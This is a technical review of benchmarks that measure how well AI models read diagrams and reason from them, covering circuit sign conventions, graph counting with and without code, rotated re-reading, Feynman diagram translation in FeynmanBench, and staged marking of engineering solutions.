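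The table gives little support for the trade-off Ravishankara sees in these results, where models that are better at physics follow instructions less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have few convention errors largely because they fail in other ways first, and each failure gets only one label. Claude Opus 4.5 matches GPT-5's accuracy with about a fifth as many convention errors.

The traps do not explain GPT-5's errors either. Sixteen of its 34 failures occurred on ordinary tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the traps than on the rest. The traps make the answers less familiar but leave the stated conventions unchanged. The experiment therefore shows frequent sign errors under common conventions, and testing unusual ones would require changing the stated conventions.

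GPT-5's failures were concentrated in particular circuits. It solved every task on ladder circuits, which repeat the same section several times, but only 30% of those on a simple two-loop circuit with opposing sources. One possible cause is that opposing sources make signs easier to confuse. The problem description may also be ambiguous about a source's direction, in which case some of the errors would be due to the test rather than the model.

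A simulator can catch a sign error only if the netlist measures the current in the direction given in the question. Simulators also have their own sign conventions. In ngspice, the current through a voltage source is positive when it enters at the plus terminal, so a battery supplying power shows a negative current. A model that copies this number into its answer without checking the arrow in the question can introduce a sign error.

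### From typed homework to handwriting

The Georgia Tech group had begun with marking homework because the models available at the time could not read circuits well enough to solve them. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to describe a diagram, and it listed a resistor that was not there. They therefore left the diagrams out, converted 283 handwritten student solutions into typed text, and gave the model a reference solution for each of the 119 problems.

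GPT-4o's judgements were correct 88.6% of the time, averaged over completeness, method, final answer, arithmetic and units. Its mistakes included rejecting −16/6 Ω because the reference answer was −8/3 Ω, which is the same value. It also marked a correct solution as wrong because the student had swapped the names of two currents.

A follow-up, *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), reduced such mistakes by giving GPT-4o separate prompts for different aspects of the marking, short descriptions of the circuits, and hints about its known errors. On 87 solutions to introductory problems, the share that GPT-4o judged correctly in every respect rose from 74.7% to 97.7%. The hints came from errors on the same collection of homework, so the gain could be smaller on new work.

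Newer models can work from images of the handwritten pages, but they still make many reading errors. For *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,334 solutions and had experts check transcriptions of 513. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made at least one error in 37.6% of these, GPT-5.1 in 71.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80.7%. Most of the errors did not affect the marks, and only 7.6% of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's errors led to a wrong mark.

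Sun and colleagues also tried to find the harmful errors automatically. A second model looked for likely misreadings in solutions that had lost points, and the system sent uncertain cases to a teaching assistant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reader, this raised exact agreement with the expert's deductions from 69.9% to 74.4%, and the assistant had to mark only 3.3% of the solutions.

More accurate transcription alone would probably not raise agreement much further. In a control using the experts' transcriptions, GPT-5.1 matched the expert's exact deductions on 74.5% of the solutions, compared with 74.3% using Gemini 3 Pro Preview's transcriptions. A graduate teaching assistant who marked the original pages matched the deductions on 81.3%.

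## Two counting questions about one drawing

Circuit problems make it difficult to compare reading with calculation, because a circuit with more components is usually harder both to read and to solve. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu separated the two by asking a model two questions about the same drawing, so that only the calculation changed.

The drawings are mostly networks of numbered circles joined by straight lines, and each question asks how many structures of a certain kind the network contains. There are no component values, polarities or units, so the test covers topology and calculation but very little convention.

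### Trees and paths

Mathematicians call the lines of a network edges. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the circles without forming a closed loop. A simple path is a route from one circle to another that visits no circle twice.

The smallest useful case is a square with a circle at each corner. Removing any one of its four sides leaves a spanning tree, so there are 4. There are 2 simple paths between opposite corners, one each way around the square.

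Listing works for a square but not for a large network. A theorem by Gustav Kirchhoff, who also gave circuit analysis its current law, gives the number of spanning trees without a list. It starts from a table with one row and one column per circle. Each diagonal entry is the number of edges at that circle. Every other entry is −1 if an edge joins the two circles and 0 if not. After deleting one row and the matching column, the determinant of the remaining table (a single number found by a fixed recipe of multiplications and additions) is the number of trees. For the square, the remaining rows are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2), and the determinant is

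2·(2·2 − 1) − 2 = 4

One of Liu's drawings has 20 circles in four rows of five. It has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 simple paths between the first and last circles, which are at opposite corners.

Counting the paths nevertheless belongs to the harder complexity class, because these classes group problems by how quickly the work grows with the input, whatever the size of the answer. Counting trees with a determinant takes roughly n³ steps for n circles, so doubling the number of circles multiplies the work by about eight, even if the number of trees grows by a factor of many billions. There is no known formula like this for paths. Whether a path can continue through a circle depends on where it has already been, and the number of situations a general method must track grows much faster than n³. Counting paths is also "#P-complete", which means that a fast method for it would give a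 fast method for a very wide range of other counting problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The classes describe what happens as drawings grow without limit, but on grids as narrow as these, a well-written program can count both trees and paths quickly. A model that reasons in writing might still do worse on the problem in the harder class, and the experiment tests whether it does.

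### Image, list and program

The main collection has 392 pairs of drawings and questions. Besides trees and paths, it covers six other counts, some involving patterns of black and white squares or networks with arrowheads. The main model was Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low thinking setting, which keeps its chain of thought fairly short.

In the first condition, the model transcribes the image and then reasons to an answer. In the text control, it gets the exact list of edges instead of the image. For a square with corners 0 and 1 at the top and 2 and 3 below, the list would be 0–1, 0–2, 1–3 and 2–3. In the code conditions, the model writes a program that contains the edges, taken either from the image or from the exact list, and a computer runs it. Using both sources lets the experiment test the reading and the program separately.

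### Errors after a correct reading

Working from the image without code, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 63% of the questions correctly. In 115 of its 144 errors (80%), it transcribed the image exactly. The other 29 errors are ambiguous, and the model also made them when working from text.

A larger run resolved most of this ambiguity. The model transcribed 384 images without being told the question, 378 of them exactly. It then answered 921 questions from these transcriptions and made 413 errors. Comparison with a reliable solver showed that 389 of the errors came from calculation alone, 23 from both reading and calculation, and one from reading alone.

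The text control supports the same conclusion. When the exact list replaced the image, accuracy on the main collection fell slightly, to 61%. A sharper scan or a typed description would not have helped with these small drawings.

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap in other models. When asked about one edge at a time, a model labelled G4 recovered every edge of all 400 graphs with 16 edges, but it answered only 43% of questions about graphs of that size correctly, even when given the graph as text. The accuracy of a second model, G12, fell from 99% with 4 edges to 71% with 16 when it worked from text, and to 41% when it worked from images. Reading each connection correctly is therefore easier than using all of them together.

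### The size of the answer

Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 38% of the tree questions and 39% of the path questions on the same 66 drawings. If complexity class determined difficulty, it should have done better on the tree questions.

The size of the answer predicted success much better. Across all the network questions, the odds of an exact answer fell by a factor of 2.38 for every tenfold increase in the correct answer. A 50% chance of success would drop to about 30% if the answer were ten times larger, and to about 15% if it were a hundred times larger. For answers of a million or more, the model was right in only 2 of 292 attempts, image and text versions combined.

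Comparisons within a single drawing support this. When the answer to the harder-class question was at least ten times larger than the answer to the easier-class one, the model solved only the easier-class question in 45 cases and only the harder-class question in 2. When the two answers were within a factor of ten, the counts were 16 and 14. Liu also selected 80 drawings on which two questions from different classes have nearly equal answers. Over eight combinations of model and thinking level, when a model solved only one of the two questions, it solved the easier-class one about 60% of the time, which is at most a small advantage.

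The comparison between trees and paths fits the rule poorly. The median number of trees was 540,011 and the median number of paths was 268, so the odds of a correct answer should have been more than ten times higher for paths. Yet the model did equally well on both. One likely reason is that a search for paths also runs into many dead ends, which add a lot of work that the final count doesn't include. Larger answers also tend to come from larger drawings, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

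The size of the answer is probably a rough measure of how many steps a written solution needs. This isn't true of most engineering quantities. For example, a resistance of 1,000,000 Ω is no harder to calculate than one of 1 MΩ.

A model that lists the structures one by one soon runs out of tokens. The longest responses in the experiment had 63,842 tokens, too few to list the 324,268 trees in the example even at one token per tree. Using the determinant avoids the list, but reminding the models of the relevant theorem or algorithm helped little. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the reminder changed accuracy by no more than eight points on seven of the eight types of question. The model already chose suitable methods when it wrote programs, but it had difficulty carrying out a long calculation without code. For a grid of 36 circles, the calculation is a determinant with 35 rows, and none of the 288 attempts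 without code on such grids, across all models and thinking levels, produced a correct tree count.

### What more reasoning achieves

Higher thinking settings, which let the model write more before answering, helped considerably. The last column below gives the count at which Gemini 3.8 Flash was right half the time.

| Thinking setting | Average tokens per response | Answer size at 50% accuracy |
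|---|---|---|
| Low | 5,700 | about 1,600 |
| Medium | 13,600 | about 32,000 |
| High | 31,900 | about 1.3 million |

Across 14 combinations of model and setting, a tenfold increase in tokens was associated with a roughly 1,700-fold increase in this halfway point. That figure mixes the effect of longer reasoning with differences between models. Within Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the increase was about 80-fold.

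Liu also ran open models with exact limits on reasoning length, which better isolates its effect. For Gemma 4, Google's open family, ten times as many tokens raised the halfway point by a factor of 3 to 19, excluding one case where the smallest model could hardly read the drawings. Even so, part of the gain came from responses that now finished before reaching the limit.

More reasoning did not help with the largest drawings, which were grids of 49 to 100 circles. At its high reasoning setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash still answered none of 60 questions correctly, whether it was given the image or the exact list.

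### Code moves the limit to reading

On the main collection, letting Gemini 3.8 Flash write a program raised its accuracy from 63% to 93% when it worked from the image, and to 96% when it had the exact list of edges. The model could usually read these small drawings and needed help only with the calculation.

The large grids show a different limit. Their answers have up to about 37 digits. Liu ran two tests, first on 24 large grids and then on 96 new ones. The table gives the number of correct answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low setting.

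| Method | First grids (60 questions) | New grids (240 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, from image or exact list | 0 | 0 |
| Program, from image | 6 | 66 |
| Program, from exact list | 57 | 216 |

The model wrote programs that solved nearly every problem when it was given an exact list, but it failed most of them when it was given the image. Almost all of the remaining difficulty was therefore in reading the image.

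The model made few errors per edge. In 384 readings of the new grids in their normal orientation, it missed 816 of 44,680 edges (1.8%) and added only 67 that were not there. But the grids averaged about 116 edges, so only 174 of the readings (45%) were exact.

A single missing edge is enough to make the count wrong. If a model overlooks one side of the square in the first example, the number of spanning trees drops from 4 to 1 and the number of paths from 2 to 1. When Liu gave the model transcriptions of the new grids to solve, none of the inexact ones led to a correct answer.

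The counting code mostly worked. Of the programs written directly from an image, 62 contained a wrong network that a reference solver could check, and 42 of these gave the exact count for that network. A user would see a program that runs without errors and prints a precise integer, much as a circuit simulator calculates precise voltages for a misread circuit.

### A second reading of a rotated copy

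The model missed 2.8% of the horizontal edges and 0.8% of the vertical ones. When Liu turned the image by 90 degrees, the misses moved to the edges that were now horizontal.

This suggested a remedy in which the model reads the drawing once upright and once as a rotated copy, and software compares the two lists. The system accepts the result where the lists agree. For each edge they disagree about, the model receives a small crop showing only the two circles and decides whether a line joins them. In the control condition, the second reading used the upright image again. The table gives results for the 96 new grids.

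| Second reading | Exact on its own | Edges missed by both readings | Grids exact after crop checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright again | 45 | 113 | 57 |
| Rotated by 90° | 8 | 7 | 86 |
| Rotated by 180° | 20 | 23 | 86 |

The rotated copies were much harder to read, yet they gave the better final result because the model answered all 2,093 crop checks correctly. This repaired every error that made the two readings disagree, so only errors that both readings shared could remain.

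A second reading is useful to the extent that its errors are independent of those in the first. Suppose each reading misses 2% of the edges. If the misses are independent, only 0.04% of the edges are missed by both readings. If both readings always miss the same edges, the figure stays at 2% and the second reading adds nothing.

The grids had 11,170 edges in total. If the errors in the two upright readings had been independent, the readings would have shared about 5 misses at the experiment's error rates, but they shared 113. The upright and 90-degree readings shared 7 misses, close to the 9 or so expected if their errors were independent.

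Four identical requests to read an upright grid never produced identical text, and they gave the same list of edges for only 26 of the 96 grids. Variation between answers is therefore weak evidence that the readings are independent, and agreement between two runs on the same image is weak evidence that the reading is right.

Turning the drawing 180 degrees worked as well as turning it 90 degrees, so the benefit seems to come from presenting the drawing differently, whatever the direction of the lines. The original reason for the 90-degree turn was that it would make horizontal edges vertical and so easier to read, but a 180-degree turn leaves them horizontal.

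Exact readings led to more correct answers. With one of the two solving prompts, the model answered 195 of the 240 questions correctly after a 90-degree second reading, 203 after a 180-degree one and 133 after a repeated upright one. With a perfect list, it answered 222 correctly. Using the 90-degree copy cost about 9 cents per grid, including the solving, compared with 8 cents for the repeated reading.

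Cropping helped only when each crop was used to answer a narrow question. A single reading of the whole image was exact for 13 of the first 24 grids. Merging readings of four overlapping parts was exact for one grid, and merging nine parts was exact for seven. The crops that helped showed two circles, and the question was whether an edge joined them. The same was true of circuits, where a close-up settled the polarity of a source but cropping the schematic lost its connections.

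### Circuit boards, blueprints and transit maps

Plain circles and lines are easier to read than most technical figures, so Liu redrew 88 networks as circuit boards with copper traces, blueprint floor plans, transit maps, and slanted desk scenes in which cords join small discs that cast shadows. Of the eight criteria set in advance for this test, Gemini 3.8 Flash met four and Gemini 3.1 Pro met three.

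The main pattern held for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Without code, its accuracy on the smaller drawings fell from 75% for answers below about 300 to 29% for answers above about 3 million, and it answered no questions correctly on the 48 large drawings. It also missed 7.3% of the horizontal edges and 1.6% of the vertical ones, both higher than on the plain grids.

A single reading was exact for 13 of the 48 large drawings. Reading four separate quarters raised this to 18. A second reading of the rotated drawing, with crop checks, raised it to 35 with a 90-degree rotation and 37 with a 180-degree rotation. The test did not include a second upright reading, so for these styles it is unclear how much of the gain came from the rotation and how much from a second reading with crop checks.

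Two of the four missed criteria barely weaken the conclusions. The plan required code to raise accuracy on the smaller drawings by 40 points, from 60% to a perfect score, but accuracy rose only to 83%. The plan also expected a 90-degree turn to beat a 180-degree one, but it did not, either here or on the plain grids.

A third result is harder to reconcile with the view that complexity class hardly matters. On 40 drawings where two questions had nearly equal answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in the easier class and 42.5% of those in the harder one. This 20-point gap exceeds the 15 points the plan allowed, but with so few drawings it could still be due to chance. The last criterion, a comparison of two other counts, failed narrowly.

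Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from code, rising from 27% to 70%, but the gain depended on the style. On transit maps it solved 7 of 30 questions with or without code, while on each of the other styles it solved at least 22 of 30 with code. Its preference for vertical edges was weaker, and reversed on transit maps.

The task is to count structures in a grid, although the pictures look like engineering drawings. Unlike these drawings, a real circuit board has component values, several layers and traces that may run anywhere. The results are best taken as evidence of how well AI models follow connections against a busy background.

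In a separate test, Liu distorted 170 of the smaller images in ten ways, including blur, slant, half resolution and wobbly lines. Only one distortion, a fairly strong JPEG compression, caused a detectable loss in accuracy. Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of the clean images exactly and 153 of the compressed ones. With even stronger compression it transcribed 160 exactly, so the loss did not simply grow with the compression.

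The same test also checks the method of assigning errors. Without code, 85% of the wrong answers on clean images came with an exact transcription. Under the harmful compression, that share fell to 51%, as expected if the method recognises reading errors. The compression affected programs more directly, reducing their correct answers from 364 to 309 of 392.

### Differences between models

How the errors divide depends on the model. Most of the Gemini models read small drawings well, though the cheapest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, transcribed only 42% of them exactly. On the new large grids, the gap between working from the exact list and working from the image was even wider for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low setting than for 3.8 Flash. Pro's programs solved 238 of 240 problems from the list and 13 from the image.

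Several open models had trouble reading even the smaller drawings. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the 32-billion-parameter version transcribed these drawings exactly in at most 20% of responses, and the 8-billion-parameter version did so in about 5%. The larger version answered 34% of the questions correctly from text and 20% from images. Unlike Gemini 3.8 Flash, this family benefits from an exact description even without tools.

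Part of the weakness may come from how such a model uses the visual information it has. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) examines the internal layers of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as it processes flowcharts. Whether an edge exists and which way it points could be recovered accurately from intermediate layers but not from the last one.

Liu's experiments cover Gemini, Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, but the test of rotated readings used only Gemini models. The experiments include no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or the Gemini 4 generation. We don't yet know how often those models miss an edge in a large drawing, or whether a rotated copy would reveal the error.

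## Feynman diagrams and the algebra they stand for

Physicists use Feynman diagrams to calculate how likely colliding particles are to turn into others. The calculation is a sum of many terms, and *Feynman Diagrams* (Weinzierl, 2025) describes each diagram as a picture of one term. Each line stands for a particle and contributes a factor to that term, whereas a line in the counting experiment only had to connect two circles. A model therefore has to recover the connections and then translate them into algebra.

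### From the picture to the expression

Lines in a Feynman diagram meet at vertices, each of which represents an interaction. Lines with a free end represent the particles that enter or leave the collision. Inner lines connect two vertices and represent particles that exist only between those two interactions. The Feynman rules assign a factor to every line and vertex.

In a standard first example, an electron and a positron (its antiparticle) annihilate and produce a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) and an antimuon. With time running from left to right, two lines come in from the left and meet at a vertex. A wavy line, which represents the photon, connects this vertex to a second one, where two lines leave to the right. Kumerički (2016), in *Feynman Diagrams for Beginners*, translates the picture as follows, where p₁ to p₄ are the momenta of the four outer particles.

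| Part of the drawing | Factor |
|---|---|
| Incoming electron | u(p₁) |
| Incoming positron | v̄(p₂) |
| Vertex where they meet | ieγ^μ |
| Photon | −ig_μν / (p₁ + p₂)² |
| Vertex where the muons appear | ieγ^ν |
| Outgoing muon | ū(p₃) |
| Outgoing antimuon | v(p₄) |

Here u and v are columns of four numbers that describe a particle's momentum and spin, and a bar marks the corresponding row. Each γ is a 4×4 matrix, e is the size of the electron's charge, and g_μν pairs up the matrices at the two vertices. The photon carries p₁ + p₂ because momentum is conserved at the first vertex. The whole diagram becomes

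[ū(p₃) ieγ^ν v(p₄)] · (−ig_μν / (p₁ + p₂)²) · [v̄(p₂) ieγ^μ u(p₁)]

The order inside each bracket matters, since a row times a matrix times a column gives a single number and other orders do not.

The constants multiply to (ie)(−i)(ie) = ie². Conventions differ on how the diagram's full product relates to the amplitude M, the quantity from which physicists calculate probabilities. Kumerički sets the product equal to −iM. Strictly, that gives M = −e²/(p₁ + p₂)² times the remaining brackets, although the printed result has no minus sign. Weinzierl's rules set the product equal to iM, which gives the opposite sign. Both conventions predict the same probability because it depends on |M|². At high energy, the density of outgoing muons is proportional to 1 + cos²θ, where θ is the angle to the beam, so they are twice as dense along the beam as at right angles to it.

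### Loops

More precise calculations add diagrams with closed loops. For I inner lines and V vertices, the number of loops is

L = I − V + 1

The example has one inner line and two vertices, so L = 0, and physicists call it a tree diagram.

There are several ways to add a loop. In one, the photon splits into a particle and its antiparticle, which merge back into a photon. In another, the electron and positron annihilate into two photons, which produce the muon pair. Both diagrams have four vertices and four inner lines, so L = 1. Cutting one photon line splits the first diagram in two, so it is reducible. Cutting any single inner line leaves the second connected, so it is irreducible.

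Loops also make the algebra harder. Momentum conservation no longer fixes every inner momentum, so the expression contains an integral. A closed loop of electrons or muons adds a factor of −1. Some diagrams also need a symmetry factor, which divides the result by the number of ways to swap inner parts without changing the diagram.

### The five checkpoints of FeynmanBench

*FeynmanBench* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, first published April 2026) tested 19 models on this translation. The team selected 2,056 diagrams from over 200,000 it had generated with FeynArts and FeynCalc, two programs physicists use for such calculations. The diagrams cover the electromagnetic, weak and strong interactions and have up to two loops.

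The prompt specifies the incoming and outgoing particles, their momenta, the direction of time, and the gauge (a convention that determines the form of the photon's factor). The model must then pass five checkpoints in order.

| Checkpoint | What must be right | Answer for the muon example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of vertices and the lines at each | Two vertices with three lines each |
| 2 | Type of every inner line | One photon |
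| 3 | Topology: which vertices each line connects | The photon joins the electron vertex to the muon vertex |
| 4 | Momentum on each line | p₁ + p₂ |
| 5 | The complete amplitude | The product above |

The two one-loop diagrams show why the third checkpoint is a separate requirement. Both have four vertices where three lines meet, two photons, and two internal electron or muon lines, so a model could list the parts of either diagram correctly without knowing how they connect.

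Wang and colleagues describe scores at the first two checkpoints as moderately strong and report that they collapse at the third. At the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the full test, 12.6%, and the median of the eight models with a published breakdown was 6.2%. At the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.3% and the other models that took the full test scored below 2%.

The table below gives the percentage of diagrams that passed the fourth checkpoint, with the number of diagrams of each type in the full test. An asterisk marks models that took only part of the test.

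| Model | Tree (103) | One loop, reducible (532) | One loop, irreducible (344) | Two loops, reducible (502) | Two loops, irreducible (575) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5* | 57.6 | 28.9 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 39.8 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 8.2 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9 | 16.2 | 28.2 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.5 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
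| GPT-5.4 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Overall scores for the partial runs are misleading. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are level on tree diagrams, but GPT-5.5 scores 39.3% overall and Sonnet 12.6%, because GPT-5.5 answered only tree diagrams and reducible one-loop diagrams. Wang and colleagues state that the partial sets keep the proportions of the full test. Judging by the scores of GPT-5.5 and the two Kimi models, however, trees made up between a quarter and just over half of these models' diagrams, compared with 5% in the full test. Kimi K2.5's score at the fourth checkpoint is also inconsistent, at 52.3% in one table and 0.2% in another.

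### Seeing parts and keeping the whole consistent

Wang and colleagues conclude that models recognise the local parts of a diagram but cannot combine them into a structure that satisfies all the constraints at once. They consider this, rather than perception, the main bottleneck. As evidence, they report answers in which the numbers of loops, lines and vertices violate L = I − V + 1. Models also confuse charged particles such as the W with neutral ones such as the Z, even where charge conservation leaves only one possibility.

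The design cannot distinguish this explanation from misreading, because there was no text control. A model may fail the third checkpoint only because it followed a line to the wrong vertex. One of the paper's four types of failure is a reading error, in which models mistake a crossing of two lines for an interaction. Miscounting a single line is also enough to violate the loop formula.

Ordinary local errors could produce much of the decline. A two-loop diagram with four outer lines and only three-line vertices has six vertices and seven inner lines. If each vertex counts as one fact and each inner line as three (its type, connection and momentum), the first four checkpoints require 27 facts. If a model gets each fact right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get all 27 right in only 6% of diagrams. That rate is within the range of the better two-loop scores in the table,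 but the near-zero scores would require less accurate reading or some further difficulty.

A model that lists a diagram's connections incorrectly may still have received the information. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* found connections represented inside a model that answered wrongly about them. It also reports that altering these internal signals changed the model's answer for some features of the diagrams.

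### How strict the marking is

A model that misses one checkpoint fails every later one, so the final score of 3.3% reflects all the earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a correct amplitude for about one in four of the diagrams for which it had the momenta right. That is a poor result, but it is far from the near-total inability a reader might infer from the final score.

The last checkpoint also requires the correct order of factors, the overall normalisation and any symmetry factor. Wang and colleagues found that models almost never tried to work out symmetry factors, which they consider a direct cause of the near-zero scores. This omission cannot explain failures on tree diagrams, where the symmetry factor is always 1. Normalisation again depends on convention. Kumerički and Weinzierl would get opposite signs for the same diagram, so a marker has to decide whether to accept both.

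Three LLM judges vote on the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints. A check of 100 decisions confirmed the majority vote in 91. The 9% disagreement is a small problem when scores are near 50%, but it is larger than almost every score at the fifth checkpoint. There is no human baseline, so the claim that anyone who knows the basic conservation laws can quickly interpret these diagrams is untested.

The test measures what models do in a single pass, and the paper does not describe giving them any tools. A physicist would rarely work out a two-loop amplitude this way, and the test's reference answers came from software.

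### The argument for memorisation

Irreducible diagrams generally have more tangled structures, so Wang and colleagues expected them to be harder for a model that reasons from the drawing. Reducible diagrams are rarer in teaching because physicists have more efficient ways to handle them, so a model that relies on memory should do worse on them. The results fit reliance on memory. Of the nine models with scores for both kinds, all but GPT-5.4 did better on irreducible one-loop diagrams than on reducible ones. On two-loop diagrams, eight of the nine did better on the irreducible kind, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on both.

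The reversal is consistent, but the two groups differ in more than familiarity. Diagrams from electromagnetism make up 37% of the reducible one-loop group and 8% of the irreducible one, while diagrams with an outer Higgs boson make up 11% and 35%, respectively. It is unclear in which direction these differences shift the scores. A fair comparison would match diagrams by interaction, outer particles and number of lines, as in the pair of muon diagrams above.

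Wang and colleagues also report that almost all of the rare complete derivations were of diagrams that appear in textbooks. But textbooks mostly print simple diagrams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 68 derivations and got the momenta right on about 59 tree diagrams, so easy tree diagrams could account for most of its successes without any memorisation.

Problems without figures provide better evidence that familiar results can mislead a model. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind Feynman diagrams. The stronger models sometimes erred by giving a well-known textbook result instead of the one the question required. Some models also gave correct answers that their written reasoning did not support, though more capable models did this less often.

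### Whether algebra is the obstacle

Results on the same collection suggest that weak algebra explains little of the failure on diagrams. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 98.7%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, solved 85.3%, including six of the seven problems on electromagnetism. On FeynmanBench, however, Opus 4.6 passed the fourth checkpoint, which comes before any full amplitude is due, on only 4.5% of diagrams.

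The two tests are not directly comparable. Many of the text problems involve no Feynman diagram, and Liu and colleagues rewrote questions until the conventions were explicit. They also let models think at length and accepted answers that an LLM judge recognised as equivalent. For GPT-6.1 Sol, algebra software alone confirmed 68% of the answers, and the judge accepted the rest. A proper control would give a model each FeynmanBench diagram as a list of vertices and lines.

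### Will the gap persist?

Wang and colleagues predict that the gap between reading parts and reasoning about the whole will persist for any notation whose meaning depends on how its parts relate. Such notations would include circuit diagrams, chemical structures and flowcharts.

Tests of small open models offer some support. In one task from *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, a model sees eight cards with prices, weights and other properties and must choose three that fit a budget and are compatible with one another. Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly but made a valid choice 19.75% of the time. Given the facts as text, it still succeeded only 33.5% of the time. FeynmanBench lacks this text-only control, which here showed that most of the difficulty remained without reading errors. However, the largest models tested have 32 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence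 about the leading systems.

Newer models have narrowed the gap in reading connections. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knossos and Ariadne*, asked models to list every part and connection in generated diagrams, including circuits, food webs and workflows. GPT-5.6 achieved F1 scores of 96.8% for parts and 81.1% for connections, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 41.2% for connections. The gap still widens with complexity, as GPT-5.6's connection score fell from 94.4% on simple diagrams to 76.8% on difficult ones. As with the large counting grids, a model can score this well and still leave many diagrams incomplete, which matters because calculating an amplitude requires every connection.

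Training on such diagrams helped even more. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score for connections rose from 46.1% to 80.0% after training, and to 91.6% when the model listed the parts before tracing the connections from about three of them at a time. Such a large gain in a small model is evidence against a permanent limit on relational notation. But the gain was partly specific to the training material. On two types of diagram from an outside collection, the trained model scored 68.6% and 53.2%, below GPT-5.6's 80.3% and 68.7%.

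Models are still worse at reproducing a whole figure than at answering questions about it. *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) found that models answered up to 86% of questions about scientific diagrams correctly but scored only 31% to 57% when they had to reproduce the diagrams as drawing code. Part of that gap is unrelated to how well models capture the relations in a diagram, because the reproduction score also counts colours, positions and exact labels. Most models reproduced diagrams better when they worked as agents, although excessive or poorly targeted searches of the drawing language's documentation made most of them worse.

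FeynCalc could do much of the algebra for Feynman diagrams, as code did for the counting problems, if the model gives it the right structure. No published FeynmanBench score comes from a model with such tools, or from GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

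## Mechanics, fluids and heat problems marked stage by stage

FeynmanBench stops giving credit at the first checkpoint a model fails, whereas *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) marks every stage of a solution, including those after a mistake. Its collection, EngVQA, dates from June 2026 and contains 696 university problems: 236 in thermodynamics, 171 in dynamics (bodies in motion), 100 in mechanics of materials (how parts bend, twist and break under load), 96 in heat and mass transfer, and 93 in fluid mechanics. An LLM judge marks the solutions under a system called EngJudge.

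### A loaded beam in eight stages

EngJudge requires a model to write its solution under eight headings. A beam problem used in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026) can illustrate them. A 6 m beam is supported at its ends, A and B. The load rises steadily from zero at A to 12 kN per metre at B, and the task is to find the force at each support. The table adds the largest bending moment, which determines how strong the beam must be.

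| Stage | Solution for the beam |
|---|---|
| 1. Problem characterisation | A beam at rest with two unknown support forces |
| 2. Assumptions | The beam's own weight is negligible |
| 3. Visual interpretation | Simple supports at both ends; the load points down and is heaviest at B |
| 4. Equation selection | Vertical forces balance, and so do moments about any point |
| 5. Logical reasoning | Replace the load by one force at its centre, take moments about A to find B, then find A |
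| 6. Algebraic accuracy | Total load 36 kN, centred 4 m from A; B = 36·4/6 = 24 kN; A = 36 − 24 = 12 kN |
| 7. Physical interpretation | B carries more because the load is heavier there |
| 8. Final answer | 12 kN at A, 24 kN at B, largest moment 27.7 kN·m |

The moment at a distance x from A is 12x − x³/3, which peaks about 3.46 m from A.

Suppose a model overlooks the support at A and treats the beam as built into a wall at B. The wall then carries all 36 kN, and the moment there is 36·2 = 72 kN·m. The algebra is correct, but a beam designed for that moment would be 2.6 times as strong as it needs to be. The opposite mistake, treating a beam built into a wall as one with two supports, would produce a beam that is far too weak.

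If the model reads the load as pointing up, every force and moment has the right size but the wrong sign. A concrete beam needs steel on the side that stretches, so the steel would go in the top instead of the bottom. A third misreading puts the heavy end of the load at A. This swaps the two support forces but leaves the largest moment at 27.7 kN·m, so a marker who checked only that moment would accept the solution.

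### How an early error affects later marks

Each stage starts with 10 marks, and the judge deducts 2, 4, 7 or 10 for each error according to its severity. A final answer within 5% of the reference loses nothing, and one that is more than 10% off normally loses 7. EngJudge then lowers each stage's mark if the stages it depends on, called its parents, scored badly:

S = Y × (average S of the parent stages) / 10

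Y is the stage's mark on its own and S is the adjusted mark. If visual interpretation loses 7 marks for the misread support, it scores 3. A flawless choice of equations that depended only on this reading would drop from 10 to 3, as would flawless algebra that depended only on those equations. A flawless stage with two parents, scoring 3 and 10, would get 6.5.

Teachers who carry a wrong value forward give credit for later steps that follow correctly from it, but Wasiq and colleagues argue that a correct derivation from a false start should not get full credit. That is reasonable for a score meant to show whether a solution is usable, but the unadjusted marks are better for finding where it went wrong.

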